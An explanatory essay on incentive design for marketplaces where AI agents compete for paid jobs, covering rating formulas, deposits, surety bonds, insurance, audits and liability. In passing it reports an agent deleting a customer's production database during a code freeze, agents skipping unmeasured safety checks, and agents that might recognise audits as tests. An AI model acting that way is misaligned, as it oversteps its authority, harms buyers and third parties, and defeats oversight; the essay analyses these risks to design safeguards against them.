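A platform has to decide how quickly old results should stop counting. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, use a formula that makes the choice explicit. After each job, the platform gives the work a quality score y between 0 and 1 and updates two totals, one for good results and one for bad:

good = λ × good + y

bad = λ × bad + (1 − y)

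rating = (good + W × a) ÷ (good + bad + W)

Here λ is a forgetting factor below 1, so each new job shrinks the weight of all earlier ones. The letter a stands for the recent average quality of all agents on that kind of task, and it is given the weight of W jobs. An agent with no record therefore starts with the average rating.

The table applies the formula to the careful and cheap agents, with W = 1, a = 0.5, and y = 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Chiu and colleagues used a forgetting factor of 0.5 in most experiments.

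| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Most evidence a rating can hold | 2 jobs' worth | 20 jobs' worth |
| Careful agent's average rating | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Cheap agent's average rating | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Drop after one failure, from a perfect record | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Jobs before a secret switch shows half its effect | 1 | 14 |

If a rating discounts old jobs quickly, a single unlucky job makes a careful agent look like a cheap one. An operator can exploit a rating that discounts them slowly by using the cheap model for a dozen jobs while still benefiting from its old record. The platform could publish both kinds of rating and investigate when the one that favors recent jobs stays well below the other.

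It also matters how a rating enters the award rule. Chiu and colleagues' simulated platform mostly ranks bids by

rating^0.6 × (budget ÷ price)^0.4.

Under this rule, the cheap agent with a rating of 0.55 can bid $12 and beat the careful agent, which has a rating of 0.88 and asks for $25. The cheap agent makes a $7 profit, but the buyer gains $43 on average instead of $65, even though both ratings are accurate. The buyer would choose correctly by multiplying each rating by the $100 value of success and subtracting the price, which gives $63 for the careful agent and $43 for the cheap one.

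### A simulated labour market

Chiu and colleagues had eight language models compete against each other and against two simple fixed strategies. In each of 100 rounds, an agent could bid on up to five jobs or skip bidding to train one of its skills. All agents started with the same skill levels. They could see recent winners and everyone's ratings, but not their competitors' bids.

| Agent | Share of all earnings | Average winning bid, as share of budget | Average rating out of 5 |
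|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 3.34 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 2.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 3.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 2.68 |
| "Greedy" fixed strategy | 5.2% | 80% | 3.33 |

GPT-OSS-120B underbid the most, won the largest share and had one of the highest ratings, so a low price alone wasn't a sign of poor work. Its lead over GPT-5 could easily be due to chance, but its low bids and high rating are clear.

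However, the simulation couldn't have shown the underbidder cutting corners, because agents had no way to save money by doing a job badly. Their skill determined the quality of their work, apart from small random variation. Agents that trained, or that bid and won nothing, also improved their skill and got a published test result that counted towards their rating. This probably helps explain how the Greedy strategy had a rating of 3.33 despite earning so little.

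The platform's rules affected prices more clearly. When it published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut each other. Winning bids near the end were lower with published prices in all ten versions of the market, averaging 61% of the budget compared with 71% without them. By Klein and Leffler's argument, lower prices also leave operators with less to lose from a bad job. A platform can keep winning prices private, although newcomers then find it harder to judge what to charge.

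Chiu and colleagues also compared flat fees with pay in proportion to quality. Buyers benefited more in every version of the simulation when pay depended on quality, with the average benefit rising from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's own scale. Agents also trained more on average, though not in every version. In the standard version, training rose only from 18% to 22% of rounds, so greater skill may not explain the whole gain.

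Ratings can also concentrate a market, because a well-rated agent can take many jobs at once. In a separate test with 100 agents that acted at random, Chiu and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get the same and close to 1 when one gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with a single type of task and 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own rating. Separate ratings also stop an agent from using its record in copywriting to win database work. But they divide each agent's record, so most agents will look new at most types of task.

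### New names and newcomers

In an open agent market, an operator caught cheating can often return under another name, which Klein and Leffler assume a seller can't do. If newcomers start with the average rating, as in the simulation, any agent with a below-average rating gains by relisting.

Acea used a similar rule, giving any contractor with fewer than seven inspections in the past year the average index of the bidders in that auction. This let new firms compete and was fairly safe because a building contractor can't easily keep starting over under a new identity. The rule would be much riskier if applied to agents, which can do so more easily.

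Shapiro's solution is to make newcomers sell their first product at the price of the lowest-quality one, so the careful agent has to do a $20 job for $5. If newcomers could charge more, an operator could deliver low-quality work at the higher price, leave and come back under a new name. In Shapiro's model, the extra profit a seller later earns from a good reputation exactly makes up for the early loss.

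The early loss has to be large enough to discourage agents from relisting under a new name. If the platform drops an agent after one failure, a new name has to cost more than $43, which takes three jobs at a $15 loss each. But the careful agent fails 10% of the time, so replacing its name would cost its operator an average of about $4.30 a job, almost its entire profit. If the platform judges agents on 20 jobs at a time instead, a new name has to cost about $320, but bad luck costs the careful operator only about 70 cents a job. Under this fairer rule, an honest newcomer has to do about 22 jobs at a loss before it can compete normally.

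Few small operators could afford to take a loss when they start out. The platform could instead tie each record to a verified person or company, so that relisting an agent doesn't erase its record. Operators give up some privacy under this approach, and it works only if the platform also checks who owns a new company. An entrance test or a deposit can replace part of the early loss.

A platform can also reserve some work for newcomers. Chiu and colleagues suggest giving lower-rated agents a better chance of being matched with jobs, to prevent a monopoly. In an open market it would be safer to favour agents with few past jobs, because favouring low ratings also rewards bad work. Suppose the platform sends one in ten $100 jobs to newcomers and half of them turn out to be cheap agents. The average success rate on those jobs is then 72.5% instead of 90%, which costs buyers $1.75 per job averaged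 over the whole market. The platform can reduce the harm by giving newcomers jobs that are easy to check and repeat.

It isn't clear how much ratings discourage entry in practice. Of the 70 firms that bid for Acea's contracts before it announced the ratings, 36 never bid afterwards, and only three new firms appeared. But the firms left gradually, with no sudden drop at the announcement.

### Fake reviews and friendly inspectors

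An operator can hire its own agent through a second account and leave a perfect review. If the platform accepts reviews only for paid jobs and takes a 5% commission, each fake $25 job costs the operator $1.25, because the operator gets the rest back.

Fast forgetting makes this especially cheap. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, three fake jobs costing $3.75 in total raise the cheap agent's score from its usual 0.53 to 0.80. With a factor of 0.95, the same increase takes 18 fake jobs and costs $22.50. Both are good investments for an operator that makes $20 on each real job.

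The platform can limit how much any one buyer adds to an agent's rating, so that an operator needs many buyer accounts instead of one to inflate the rating. The limit also reduces the credit an honest agent gets from a loyal customer. It does little good if buyer accounts are free to create, so the platform has to verify buyers as well as operators.

Inspections are harder to fake if the seller can't choose the inspector. Each week Acea picked work sites at random, and it picked each three-person inspection team at random from about a dozen engineers. A platform could do the same with finished jobs and independent inspectors. Inspecting one job in 20 at $20 per inspection would add an average of $1 per job. Acea reported no collusion to Andreyanov and colleagues, which is encouraging but doesn't rule it out. Chiu and colleagues left fake feedback and collusion out of their simulation, so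 it can't show how well a rating formula withstands them.

### When the model changes but the name doesn't

A record describes the agent that did the past work, which may differ from the agent bidding today. If the platform starts a new record with every model version, old results can't mislead buyers, but an operator loses its reputation each time it improves its agent. Some operators would delay upgrades or hide them.

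When an agent is upgraded, the platform can compromise by keeping the old record at reduced weight. For example, suppose a careful agent has a rating of 0.88 and a forgetting factor of 0.95. If the platform cuts the weight of its old evidence to a quarter, the rating falls only to 0.83, but new results count for more. If the new version succeeds just 55% of the time, the rating will be about 0.63 after ten jobs, compared with 0.75 if the platform had kept the full record. If the upgrade is good, the only downside for the operator is the small initial drop.

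This relies on operators to announce their changes. To catch unannounced changes, the platform can retest any agent that fails three or more of its last ten jobs. About 90% of agents that had switched to the cheap model would fail that often, but so would 7% of careful agents. The platform therefore pays for some unnecessary tests, and a dishonest operator still wins several jobs on its old reputation.

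### Buyers who can't judge the work

Anthropic's Project Deal suggested that many buyers can't tell good work from mediocre work. Chiu and colleagues point to evidence that ratings on freelance platforms tend to bunch near the top, which makes them less useful for telling workers apart.

Acea avoided this problem by having its inspectors record whether each contractor had met specific requirements, rather than give a general opinion. A platform could likewise replace five-star ratings with questions that the buyer can answer by checking. For a database move, it might ask whether the record counts match, whether customers can log in, and whether the agent asked for more money than it bid. But someone has to write a list for each kind of task, and operators will concentrate on whatever the questions cover. Steps that leave no trace, including some safety checks, won't affect the rating.

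Some faults appear only later. The shop might not notice for a month that 200 customers have lost their order histories. The platform could ask for a second report after 30 days and give it more weight than the first. But the delay gives a dishonest operator another month to win work with its old rating, and it makes an honest newcomer wait longer to build a record.

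## Requiring bonds and deposits

A bad rating makes it harder for an operator to win future work, but this matters little to an operator that plans to disappear or relist under a new name. If the operator has to post a deposit before the job starts, the platform can take it as soon as the work fails, whatever the operator plans to do next.

### Whose money is at risk

Three arrangements hold money until someone has judged the work, and it's easy to confuse them.

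| Arrangement | Whose money | What happens if the work fails |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The buyer's | The buyer gets its payment back |
| Deposit (also called a stake) | The operator's | The operator loses it |
| Surety bond | A guarantor's | The guarantor finishes the job or pays, up to the size of the bond |

With escrow, the operator knows the money exists and the buyer knows it won't pay for failed work. But escrow deters overclaiming no more than payment on success does, so the cheap agent from the $100 job still underbids the careful one.

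*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard that uses escrow alone when the buyer risks only the fee, as when ordering a slide deck. When an agent controls the buyer's money before anyone can check the result, it adds a deposit and a guarantor. The shop's database move is closer to the second case, because the agent gets access to the records on the first day.

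### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose the shop pays only on success, takes the lowest price, and keeps the operator's deposit if the job fails. The operator breaks even at

bid = (cost + failure probability × deposit) ÷ success probability.

| Deposit | Careful agent's break-even bid | Cheap agent's break-even bid |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $22.22 | $9.09 |
| $10 | $23.33 | $17.27 |
| $18.57 | $24.29 | $24.29 |
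| $30 | $25.56 | $33.64 |
| $50 | $27.78 | $50.00 |

Each extra dollar of deposit adds 11 cents to the careful agent's bid and 82 cents to the cheap agent's. Once the deposit passes about $18.57, the careful agent bids less, and neither agent has had to state a success probability. With a $50 deposit, an operator that knows its agent succeeds 55% of the time would have to bid below $27.78 to win, and would lose more than $12 a job on average.

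A larger deposit isn't always better. With a $50 deposit, the careful agent wins even a job worth $30, on which it produces an average of $7 after running costs, while the cheap agent would have produced $11.50.

To avoid this, the shop can set the deposit so that the deposit plus the price roughly equals what success is worth to the shop. The operator then gains or loses as much from the result as the shop does, much as under Porter's payment rule. For the $100 job, the deposit would be $70, and the careful agent would then bid $30.

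A buyer can also size a deposit to guard against lowball bids. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent that abandons a job might have to cover the difference in price when the buyer auctions the job again. If the $40 bidder abandons the database move and the next bid is $70, the first bidder's operator would owe $30. A deposit of at least $30 ensures the shop can collect that amount, though it doesn't cover losses from a missed Friday deadline.

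### Operators that believe their own claims

Deposits work much less well against honest mistakes. Suppose the cheap agent's operator believes that the agent succeeds 90% of the time. The operator then calculates its bid with the same probabilities as the careful operator, but with a cost of $5 instead of $20, so it bids $16.67 less whatever the size of the deposit.

With a $50 deposit, it bids $11.11 against the careful agent's $27.78 and wins. On average it then loses

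$5 + 0.45 × $50 − 0.55 × $11.11 = $21.39

a job. An operator with $500 can keep this up for about 23 jobs. A deposit therefore deters liars before they bid, but it removes self-deceived operators only by taking their money. In a market that is easy to enter, another one may well have arrived by then.

As under Porter's rule, the careful operator suffers more than the shop, which collects the forfeited deposits and gains about $71 on an average job. If the platform kept the deposits, the shop's average gain would fall to $49.

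A guarantor can correct the mistake before the auction if it knows the agent better than the operator does. Suppose one has tested both agents and charges each a fee equal to its average payout on a $50 bond. That is $5 a job for the careful agent and $22.50 for the cheap one. The cheap agent's operator still believes in its 90%, but it has to add the fee to its costs:

($5 + $22.50) ÷ 0.90 = $30.56.

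The careful agent bids $27.78 as before, and wins. The bond has to be about $43, compared with $18.57 for the deposit that stops a liar, because the operator still underestimates how often it will go unpaid. A real guarantor would also charge a fee.

### How surety bonds work in construction

The United States has required surety bonds on public construction since 1894. At the time, anyone could set up as a builder, and many firms that failed during public projects had been close to bankruptcy before they won the contracts. According to Calveras and colleagues, the current law covers federal construction contracts above $100,000. If the builder defaults, the guarantor can finish the job, find another builder, or pay the buyer's costs up to the bond's limit.

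Calveras and colleagues add such bonds to their model of bidders with little to lose. As before, the job is equally likely to cost $80 or $120, and a firm that can't absorb the $20 loss bids too low. Now the winner has to buy a bond. Guarantors find out each firm's assets and compete until they earn only the 5% interest they could have got elsewhere on the money they set aside.

The smallest bond that ends the problem is

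extra cost if things go badly ÷ chance that they go well = $20 ÷ 0.5 = $40.

With that bond, every firm bids $100 plus 5% of $40, or $102. The fees explain why the poor firms stop underbidding:

| Firm's assets | Guarantor's fee | Firm's money after the $102 payment and the fee | Guarantor adds if the job costs $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $22 | $80 | $40 |
| $4 | $18 | $88 | $32 |
| $10 | $12 | $100 | $20 |
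| $20 | $2 | $120 | $0 |

A poor firm now pays for its possible losses in advance through the fee instead of leaving them to the buyer, so it gains nothing by gambling. The first row also shows why the bond has to be $40. If the job goes badly, finishing it costs the guarantor $40, the same as paying out the bond. If the bond were smaller, the guarantor would rather pay it and leave the job unfinished.

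A $20 bond, for example, raises the $4 firm's bid from $84 to $95, but a solvent firm bids $101 and still loses.

Even with the $40 bond, poor firms can still win, because all firms bid the same and have an equal chance. But the job gets finished whoever wins. The buyer pays an extra $2 and avoids the $128 it could expect to spend when a nearly bankrupt firm won without a bond.

### When a bond is larger than necessary

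American public buyers usually require a bond equal to the contract price. In the example, the price P then has to cover 5% interest on itself:

P = $100 + 0.05 × P, so P = $105.26.

The buyer pays $3.26 more than with the $40 bond and gets the same protection. The waste is greater on predictable jobs. If the cost could only be $98 or $102, a $4 bond would be enough and the price would be $100.20, but a bond equal to the price would still raise it to $105.26.

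Calveras and colleagues therefore recommend basing the bond on how uncertain the cost is, with a smaller bond for a local road than for a tunnel under the English Channel. In their simulations, the best bond also rises with the number of bidders and the cost of a bankruptcy, and falls when firms are richer or interest rates are higher. It doesn't depend on the job's expected cost.

The model applies only partly to agents. Its firms either finish the job properly or go bankrupt, but an agent can also finish a job badly, for example by delivering a database with missing records. A bond that covers bad work as well as abandoned work may need to be larger than the formula suggests.

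### Why a letter of credit can make default more likely

A bank's letter of credit also promises the buyer a fixed sum if the builder fails. But the bank first makes the builder pledge assets to cover that sum, so the bank risks nothing and has no reason to investigate the builder. A surety company risks its own money, so it asks for audited accounts, a business plan, a list of completed jobs and letters of recommendation, and it charges risky firms more.

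The pledge also ties up money that the builder may need during the job. If a job might cost $120, for a loss of $20, a firm with $50 could absorb that loss. But if the firm must pledge $40 for a letter of credit, it has only $10 available and may run out of cash halfway through. To be safe, a firm now needs $60 instead of $20. The requirement keeps out firms with less than $40 and makes those with between $40 and $60 more likely to run out of cash.

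An operator's deposit in an agent market works much more like a letter of credit than a surety bond. The platform locks up the operator's own money, and nobody has checked the operator. An agent building a database could need more tokens than expected and stop at record 30,000 while its operator has $40 locked in the deposit. If the buyer agrees, the platform could let the operator spend some of the deposit on model charges for that job. The buyer would have less protection but might get the finished database.

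### Buyers who reject good work

A deposit gives the buyer the same reason to lie as the fines in Porter's rule do. If the shop called the careful agent's work a failure, it would save the $27.78 fee and collect the $50 deposit.

Some evidence suggests that buying agents underpay even when they have no deposit to win by doing so. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a test market in which 25 language-model agents hire each other for coding, data and document work. The contract guarantees the seller half of its bid, and the buyer decides whether to pay the rest after seeing the work. Liu and colleagues count a "false dispute" when work that passed objective grading earns less than 95% of the bid. They report that trade produced real gains but friction over payment persisted.

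Honest operators have to charge for this risk. If buyers falsely reject one good job in ten, the careful agent's break-even bid with a $50 deposit rises from $27.78 to $36.42.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes making buyers risk money when they complain. The seller posts a stake before starting, and the work counts as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses their money. With $50 at stake on each side, a shop that makes a false complaint gains $77.78 if the panel believes it and loses $50 if not. The panel must reject more than 61% of false complaints to make them unprofitable on average.

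The platform could also send the forfeited money to someone other than the buyer. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of agents, splits it equally between a treasury and an insurance pool. A buyer then gains less by lying, but an honest buyer gets compensation only if the pool pays.

### Failures that nobody notices

A deposit deters bad work only if someone detects the failure. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulated consumer-to-consumer marketplaces run by language-model agents and applied an idealized inspection to each transaction. The inspection rejected 13% to 17% of transactions. Another 32% to 54% counted as completed, even though the researchers had linked them to at least one failure. Forfeiting deposits only when the inspection rejected a transaction would have left most of the transactions with failures unpenalized.

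Suppose the shop's check catches only 30% of failures, and the shop pays for the rest as if they had succeeded. The cheap agent then gets paid 86.5% of the time. The deposit needed to make the careful agent the lower bidder rises from $18.57 to about $119, more than the job is worth. Spending a few dollars on better checks would probably help more than requiring the larger deposit.

### Paying for damage by formula

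Panels are slow and can be wrong, so it helps to agree in advance on facts that a machine can check. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a system that does this for damage like deleted database rows. The paper mentions a real case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze.

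Before the job, the parties agree on what the agent may access, how to restore it, what evidence counts, and how to calculate the payout. For a database, the payout might be based on rows lost and minutes of downtime, up to $1,000. The operator or a guarantor locks a bond in a program on a blockchain so that neither party can release it alone. If something goes wrong, the system first tries to restore the data, for example from a snapshot. The bond pays only for the damage that remains.

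A claim with good enough evidence is approved automatically unless someone challenges it. A receipt signed by the database provider is good enough, but a claim backed only by a receipt from the operator's own software goes to arbitration. The system excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and damaged reputations, because nobody can undo the harm or set a reliable limit on the loss beforehand.

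In simulations with invented faults, bonds reduced uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local recovery alone. A trusted platform that held the money and used the same formula did equally well. A blockchain helps only if the parties don't trust a platform to hold the money and pay it out.

The results were much worse when nobody challenged inflated claims, with losses about five times as high. That could easily happen with small jobs. A challenger has to post money too, and with equal amounts at stake, challenging is worthwhile only if the chance that the claim is false exceeds

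(1 + inspection cost ÷ amount at stake) ÷ 2.

If $10 is at stake and an inspection costs $5, a challenger has to be at least 75% sure before it inspects. If the inspection costs $10, challenging never pays. The system was also vulnerable to collusion. When dishonest challengers controlled half of the votes on disputes, the false-rejection rate reached 58%.

Settlement costs depend heavily on network fees. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work that an undisputed claim requires. That work would cost about 6 cents at the fee rate on their test network and $278 at the much higher rate they also considered, which is too much for anyone to file a claim on a $100 job.

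### What agent markets do now

Most arrangements that already handle real payments put the buyer's money at risk, not the operator's. Xiong and colleagues describe one example, Virtuals Protocol's Agent Commerce Protocol, in which the buyer's payment goes into an escrow contract shared by all jobs. The contract later pays the provider, after deducting fees for the platform and the evaluator.

Common payment standards don't provide escrow. According to Hua and colleagues, x402, which lets software pay for web services, has none of its own. Google's AP2 proves that a user authorised a purchase, but defines neither escrow nor a way to resolve disputes.

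OKX planned both for its marketplace. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* names GenLayer as the partner contributing the dispute technology. In October 2026, the head of the payments company Circle outlined a system in which AI jurors and human arbitrators would decide whether to release payment for disputed work. He didn't describe the system as live, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*.

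As of early December 2026, no live agent market seems to have published how large its deposits are, how often operators lose them or how often buyers win disputes. The closest figure is a count of payments from Xiong and colleagues, who found 669 customer reviews on the Base network that carried an x402 payment identifier. That count doesn't show how many of those jobs went wrong.

### Able operators without savings

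A deposit keeps out operators that have no money, including good ones. Locking up $1,000 for a week costs only about a dollar in lost interest at 5% a year. But an operator needs that $1,000 upfront to run 20 jobs at once with a $50 deposit on each. A careful newcomer that can afford only one $50 deposit has a 41% chance of losing it within five jobs.

The platform shouldn't let one deposit back several jobs unless it is large enough to cover them all. If $50 backs ten jobs and all of them fail, each buyer gets $5. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, a new job is accepted only if the bond covers the combined largest possible payouts on that job and every job still open.

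Reducing the deposit as an operator builds a record would be safer. As with ratings, the careful operator has no reason to switch to the cheap model if a failure costs it more than about $43, counting the unpaid fee, the lost deposit and lost future business. An established operator with $43 of future profit at stake needs no deposit to deter it from switching. A newcomer could start with small jobs that require only a small deposit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly suggests capping the value of transactions for agents that have not yet earned trust.

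A guarantor could also help, because a $5 fee per job is easier to raise than a $50 deposit. But a guarantor knows as little about a newcomer as buyers do until someone pays for a test. In the construction model, even a firm with no assets can buy a bond because the buyer pays the firm before work starts, but an operator that is paid only on success has to raise the fee before it earns anything from the job.

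### Insurance that charges everyone the same

If an insurer can't tell careful agents from cheap ones, it may bring back the problem that deposits solve. Suppose half of all agents are of each type, and the insurer charges every agent its average payout, $13.75, to cover a $50 deposit. The careful agent's break-even bid is now $37.50 and the cheap agent's is $34.09. The cheap agent wins again because careful operators' premiums help pay for its failures.

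Fees that depend on risk avoid this if the insurer's estimates are good. Hua and colleagues use the formula

fee = estimated failure probability × amount not covered by the operator's deposit × (1 + markup).

In their example, an agent exchanges $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 service fee. Its operator posts $1, and the user pays the insurer 20 cents. If the exchange goes wrong in a way the policy covers, the operator loses up to its $1 and the insurer pays the rest, up to a limit. With $9 left to cover, 20 cents would be a fair price if the agent failed about 2% of the time.

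Small errors in the estimate can be expensive for the best agents. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time, and the insurer misses 20% of bad jobs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. By the formula that Hua and colleagues use for a noisy insurer, the estimate is

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.75%,

so for the same deposit the user pays almost six times the fair fee. Hua and colleagues tested their design in a simulation of 5,000 jobs that they didn't calibrate to real failure rates, so it can't show what such insurance would cost.

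When an agent hires other agents, someone also has to be liable for their mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect guarantees the work of the agents it hires, which gives it a reason to check them. That guarantee covers losses only up to the amount the agent's operator can pay.

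### When many agents fail together

Guarantors and insurers rely on failures being spread out. Suppose a guarantor backs 100 jobs a day by careful agents, with a $50 bond on each, and expects ten to fail, at a cost of $500. If the failures are independent, fewer than one day in 1,000 will have more than 20, so a reserve of $1,000 is almost always enough.

Now suppose all the agents run on the same model, and a faulty update or a new kind of misleading input makes 60% of jobs fail on one day in 20. If about 7.4% fail on the other days, the average failure rate is still 10%. The guarantor's fees look correct, but on a bad day it owes about $3,000 and has only $1,000.

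Bindschaedler and colleagues found a similar limit in their simulation. A bond ten times the largest single payout covered bursts of up to eight failures but fell short when 16 happened together. For such shortfalls, they suggest giving some claims priority, paying all claims in part, or buying outside cover.

Failures can also spread through contracts. *Network and Risk Analysis of Surety Bonds* (Broderick, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2025) models this using an insurer's data on a network of about 30,000 organisations. In the model, a subcontractor's failure makes the firm that hired it more likely to fail. Including this effect raised the insurer's estimated exposure by only about 2%, but it also raised the estimated chance of very large losses. While failures among builders spread one contract at a time, a fault in an AI model can affect every agent that uses it on the same day.

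Separate deposits protect buyers better than a shared reserve when many jobs fail at once. If 60 jobs fail and each has its own $50 deposit, all 60 buyers get their $50. A guarantor can get some of this protection by limiting how many jobs it backs for any one model version. To do that, it has to know which model each agent actually uses, and an operator that secretly switched to a cheaper model won't have told the guarantor.

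## Keeping safety work from being cut

Suppose an agent moves all 40,000 records by Friday, the counts match, and every customer can log in. But it used an administrator's password when one with limited access would have been enough, sent a few thousand addresses to an outside service for reformatting, and never checked whether strangers could reach the new database. The job still passes all the shop's tests. If the addresses leak eight months later, the shop may not connect the leak with a $70 job, and most of the harm will fall on customers who never chose the agent.

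Payment on success, ratings and deposits all miss this kind of failure, and an agent that skips safety work can bid less because it saves money.

The buyer may not want the safety work if most of the harm would fall on others. Suppose a shop is hiring an agent, and $4 of checks would lower the chance of a leak that does $20,000 of harm from 0.15% to 0.05%. The checks prevent $20 of harm on average, well above their cost. But if only $3,000 of the harm from a leak would fall on the shop, the checks save the shop only $3 on average, so it does better by hiring an agent that skips them.

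### How pay for results draws effort away from care

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is about how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. One example is teachers paid by their students' test scores, who may drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In their model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks, and attention to one makes attention to the others more costly. Suppose the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. The best reward for a unit of measured work is then

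reward = B₁ − d × B₂,

where B₁ is the value of another unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of another unit of unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If an hour spent moving records is worth $10, an hour of safety work is worth $15, and each extra hour of the first displaces half an hour of the second, the best reward is $2.50 an hour, not $10. If an hour of safety work is worth more than $20, the shop shouldn't reward speed at all.

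Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case is a home contractor whose work is worthless without some attention to things the homeowner can't measure. Any bonus for something measurable, such as finishing on time, leads the contractor to attend only to that, so a fixed wage is best. They use this to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for punctuality, although delays are common. Commercial builders' contracts often do, because commercial buyers find it easier to specify and monitor quality.

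The fixed wage doesn't carry over well to agent markets. It works in the economic model because the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus, whereas an operator on a flat fee earns the most by running the cheapest agent it can. A language model may be closer to the willing contractor, since its developer can train it to work carefully without extra pay. But the operator writes the instructions and decides how many tokens the agent may use.

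Two other results are more useful to the shop. When an employer can't measure an important task, it can restrict what else the worker can do, which replaces some of the missing incentive. It can also put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. The shop could pay one agent to move the records only if it succeeds, and pay another operator's agent a flat fee to make the backup and control access. The second agent would gain nothing from a faster move. Its operator could still save money by doing nothing, but the shop would only have to check a backup and a list of permissions.

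Some buyers shouldn't use the market. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than independent ones, where individual sales were hard to measure. Similarly, a shop that can't check how carefully an outside agent works may do better to run an agent itself, under instructions and spending limits it sets.

### Harm larger than the operator's assets

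Lawsuits could in principle make operators pay for the leaks they cause, but *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how limited liability weakens this deterrent. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000.

If x is the cost of care and p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, the best level for everyone together minimises

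x + p(x) × harm.

An operator that cares only about its average profit, and whose assets are smaller than the harm, minimises

x + p(x) × assets.

The table shows the operator's average gain from the $4 checks, which depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, an operator pays whenever its agent causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if the agent also took too little care, so doing the checks removes its liability.

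| Operator's assets | Gain under strict liability | Gain under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| $3,000 | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| $20,000 | $20.00 | $30.00 |

Operators with less than $4,000 to lose skip the checks under strict liability, but under negligence the threshold falls to about $2,670. An operator with $3,000 therefore does the checks only under negligence. If victims trace only one leak in four to the agent that caused it, both thresholds are four times as high. A negligence rule also requires someone to prove what the agent did, which may be impossible without good records.

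Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that insurance requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't. If the insurer can see whether the agent does the checks, it can charge $20 less when the agent does them, and the operator will spend the $4 on them. If the insurer can't see this, a fully insured operator pays the same premium either way and loses nothing in a leak. It then has no financial reason to take care, even if it is rich enough that it would have done the checks without insurance.

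The law could instead require operators to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this would shut out some firms that should be in business. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but the average is only about $100,000 because accidents are unlikely. A $2 million requirement would exclude firms that could easily pay the $100,000. In the shop's case, a careful agent causes $10 of expected harm per job, but a $20,000 requirement would exclude most people who run a single agent.

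### How many jobs to audit

An audit can penalise an operator for skipping the checks even when no harm follows. If skipping saves $4, doing the checks is more profitable when

chance of being caught × penalty > $4.

| Share of jobs audited | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $400 |
| 5% | $80 |
| 10% | $40 |
| about 22% | $18.57 |

The last penalty is the deposit that made the careful agent the lower bidder on the $100 job. It deters skipped checks only if someone audits more than 20% of jobs. If the operator also loses its $24.29 fee when it fails an audit, auditing about 9% of jobs is enough.

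Large penalties are cheaper than frequent audits. At $20 an audit, auditing 5% of jobs costs $1 per job, while auditing 22% costs more than $4 per job, which is more than the safety checks themselves cost. But the platform can't collect more than the operator can pay. If it can collect only $30, it has to audit more than 13% of jobs. This is a milder form of Shavell's problem, since an $80 penalty is much easier to collect than $20,000 in damages.

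Auditors make mistakes too. If they notice only half of the skipped checks, the penalty at a 5% audit rate has to double from $80 to $160. Wrongly failing a careful agent is a smaller problem at these rates. If it happened in 2% of audits, an $80 penalty would cost a careful operator an average of 8 cents a job.

The platform should choose which jobs to audit after the work is finished, so that agents can't recognise an audit while they work, as they might recognise a test. Auditing afterwards depends on evidence that the agent couldn't have altered, such as the database's own record of who opened what.

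### When the lowest price buys the least care

If safety work costs money and the contract can't specify it, the lowest bidder may be the one that does the least of it. In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) studied purchases where each seller knows its own quality but the buyer doesn't. They conclude that choosing the lowest bidder typically gets the buyer the lowest-quality object, and that the buyer often does better by making each supplier a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn.

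The most the buyer can do is give cheap and expensive agents the same chance of winning. If high bids won more often than low ones, cheap agents would bid high too.

Suppose two agents bid, and each one's running cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $20 and $40. In a second-price auction, the winner costs $26.67 to run on average, and the buyer pays $33.33 on average. If the buyer instead picks an agent at random and offers it $40, the agent costs $30 to run on average. The buyer pays $6.67 more for an agent that costs $3.33 more to run. Picking at random is therefore worthwhile for the buyer only if each extra dollar of running cost brings more than $2 of value.

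The $4 of checks easily meets this standard, because each dollar prevents $5 of harm. But agents' costs also differ because some waste tokens. If safety work accounts for less than 40% of the difference, the ordinary auction is better.

*Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2023) proposes a compromise called the lowball lottery auction. The price starts high and falls, and bidders drop out when it gets too low for them. If only one bidder is left, that bidder wins at the current price. But the price can't fall below a floor, and if several bidders remain at the floor, the buyer picks one at random.

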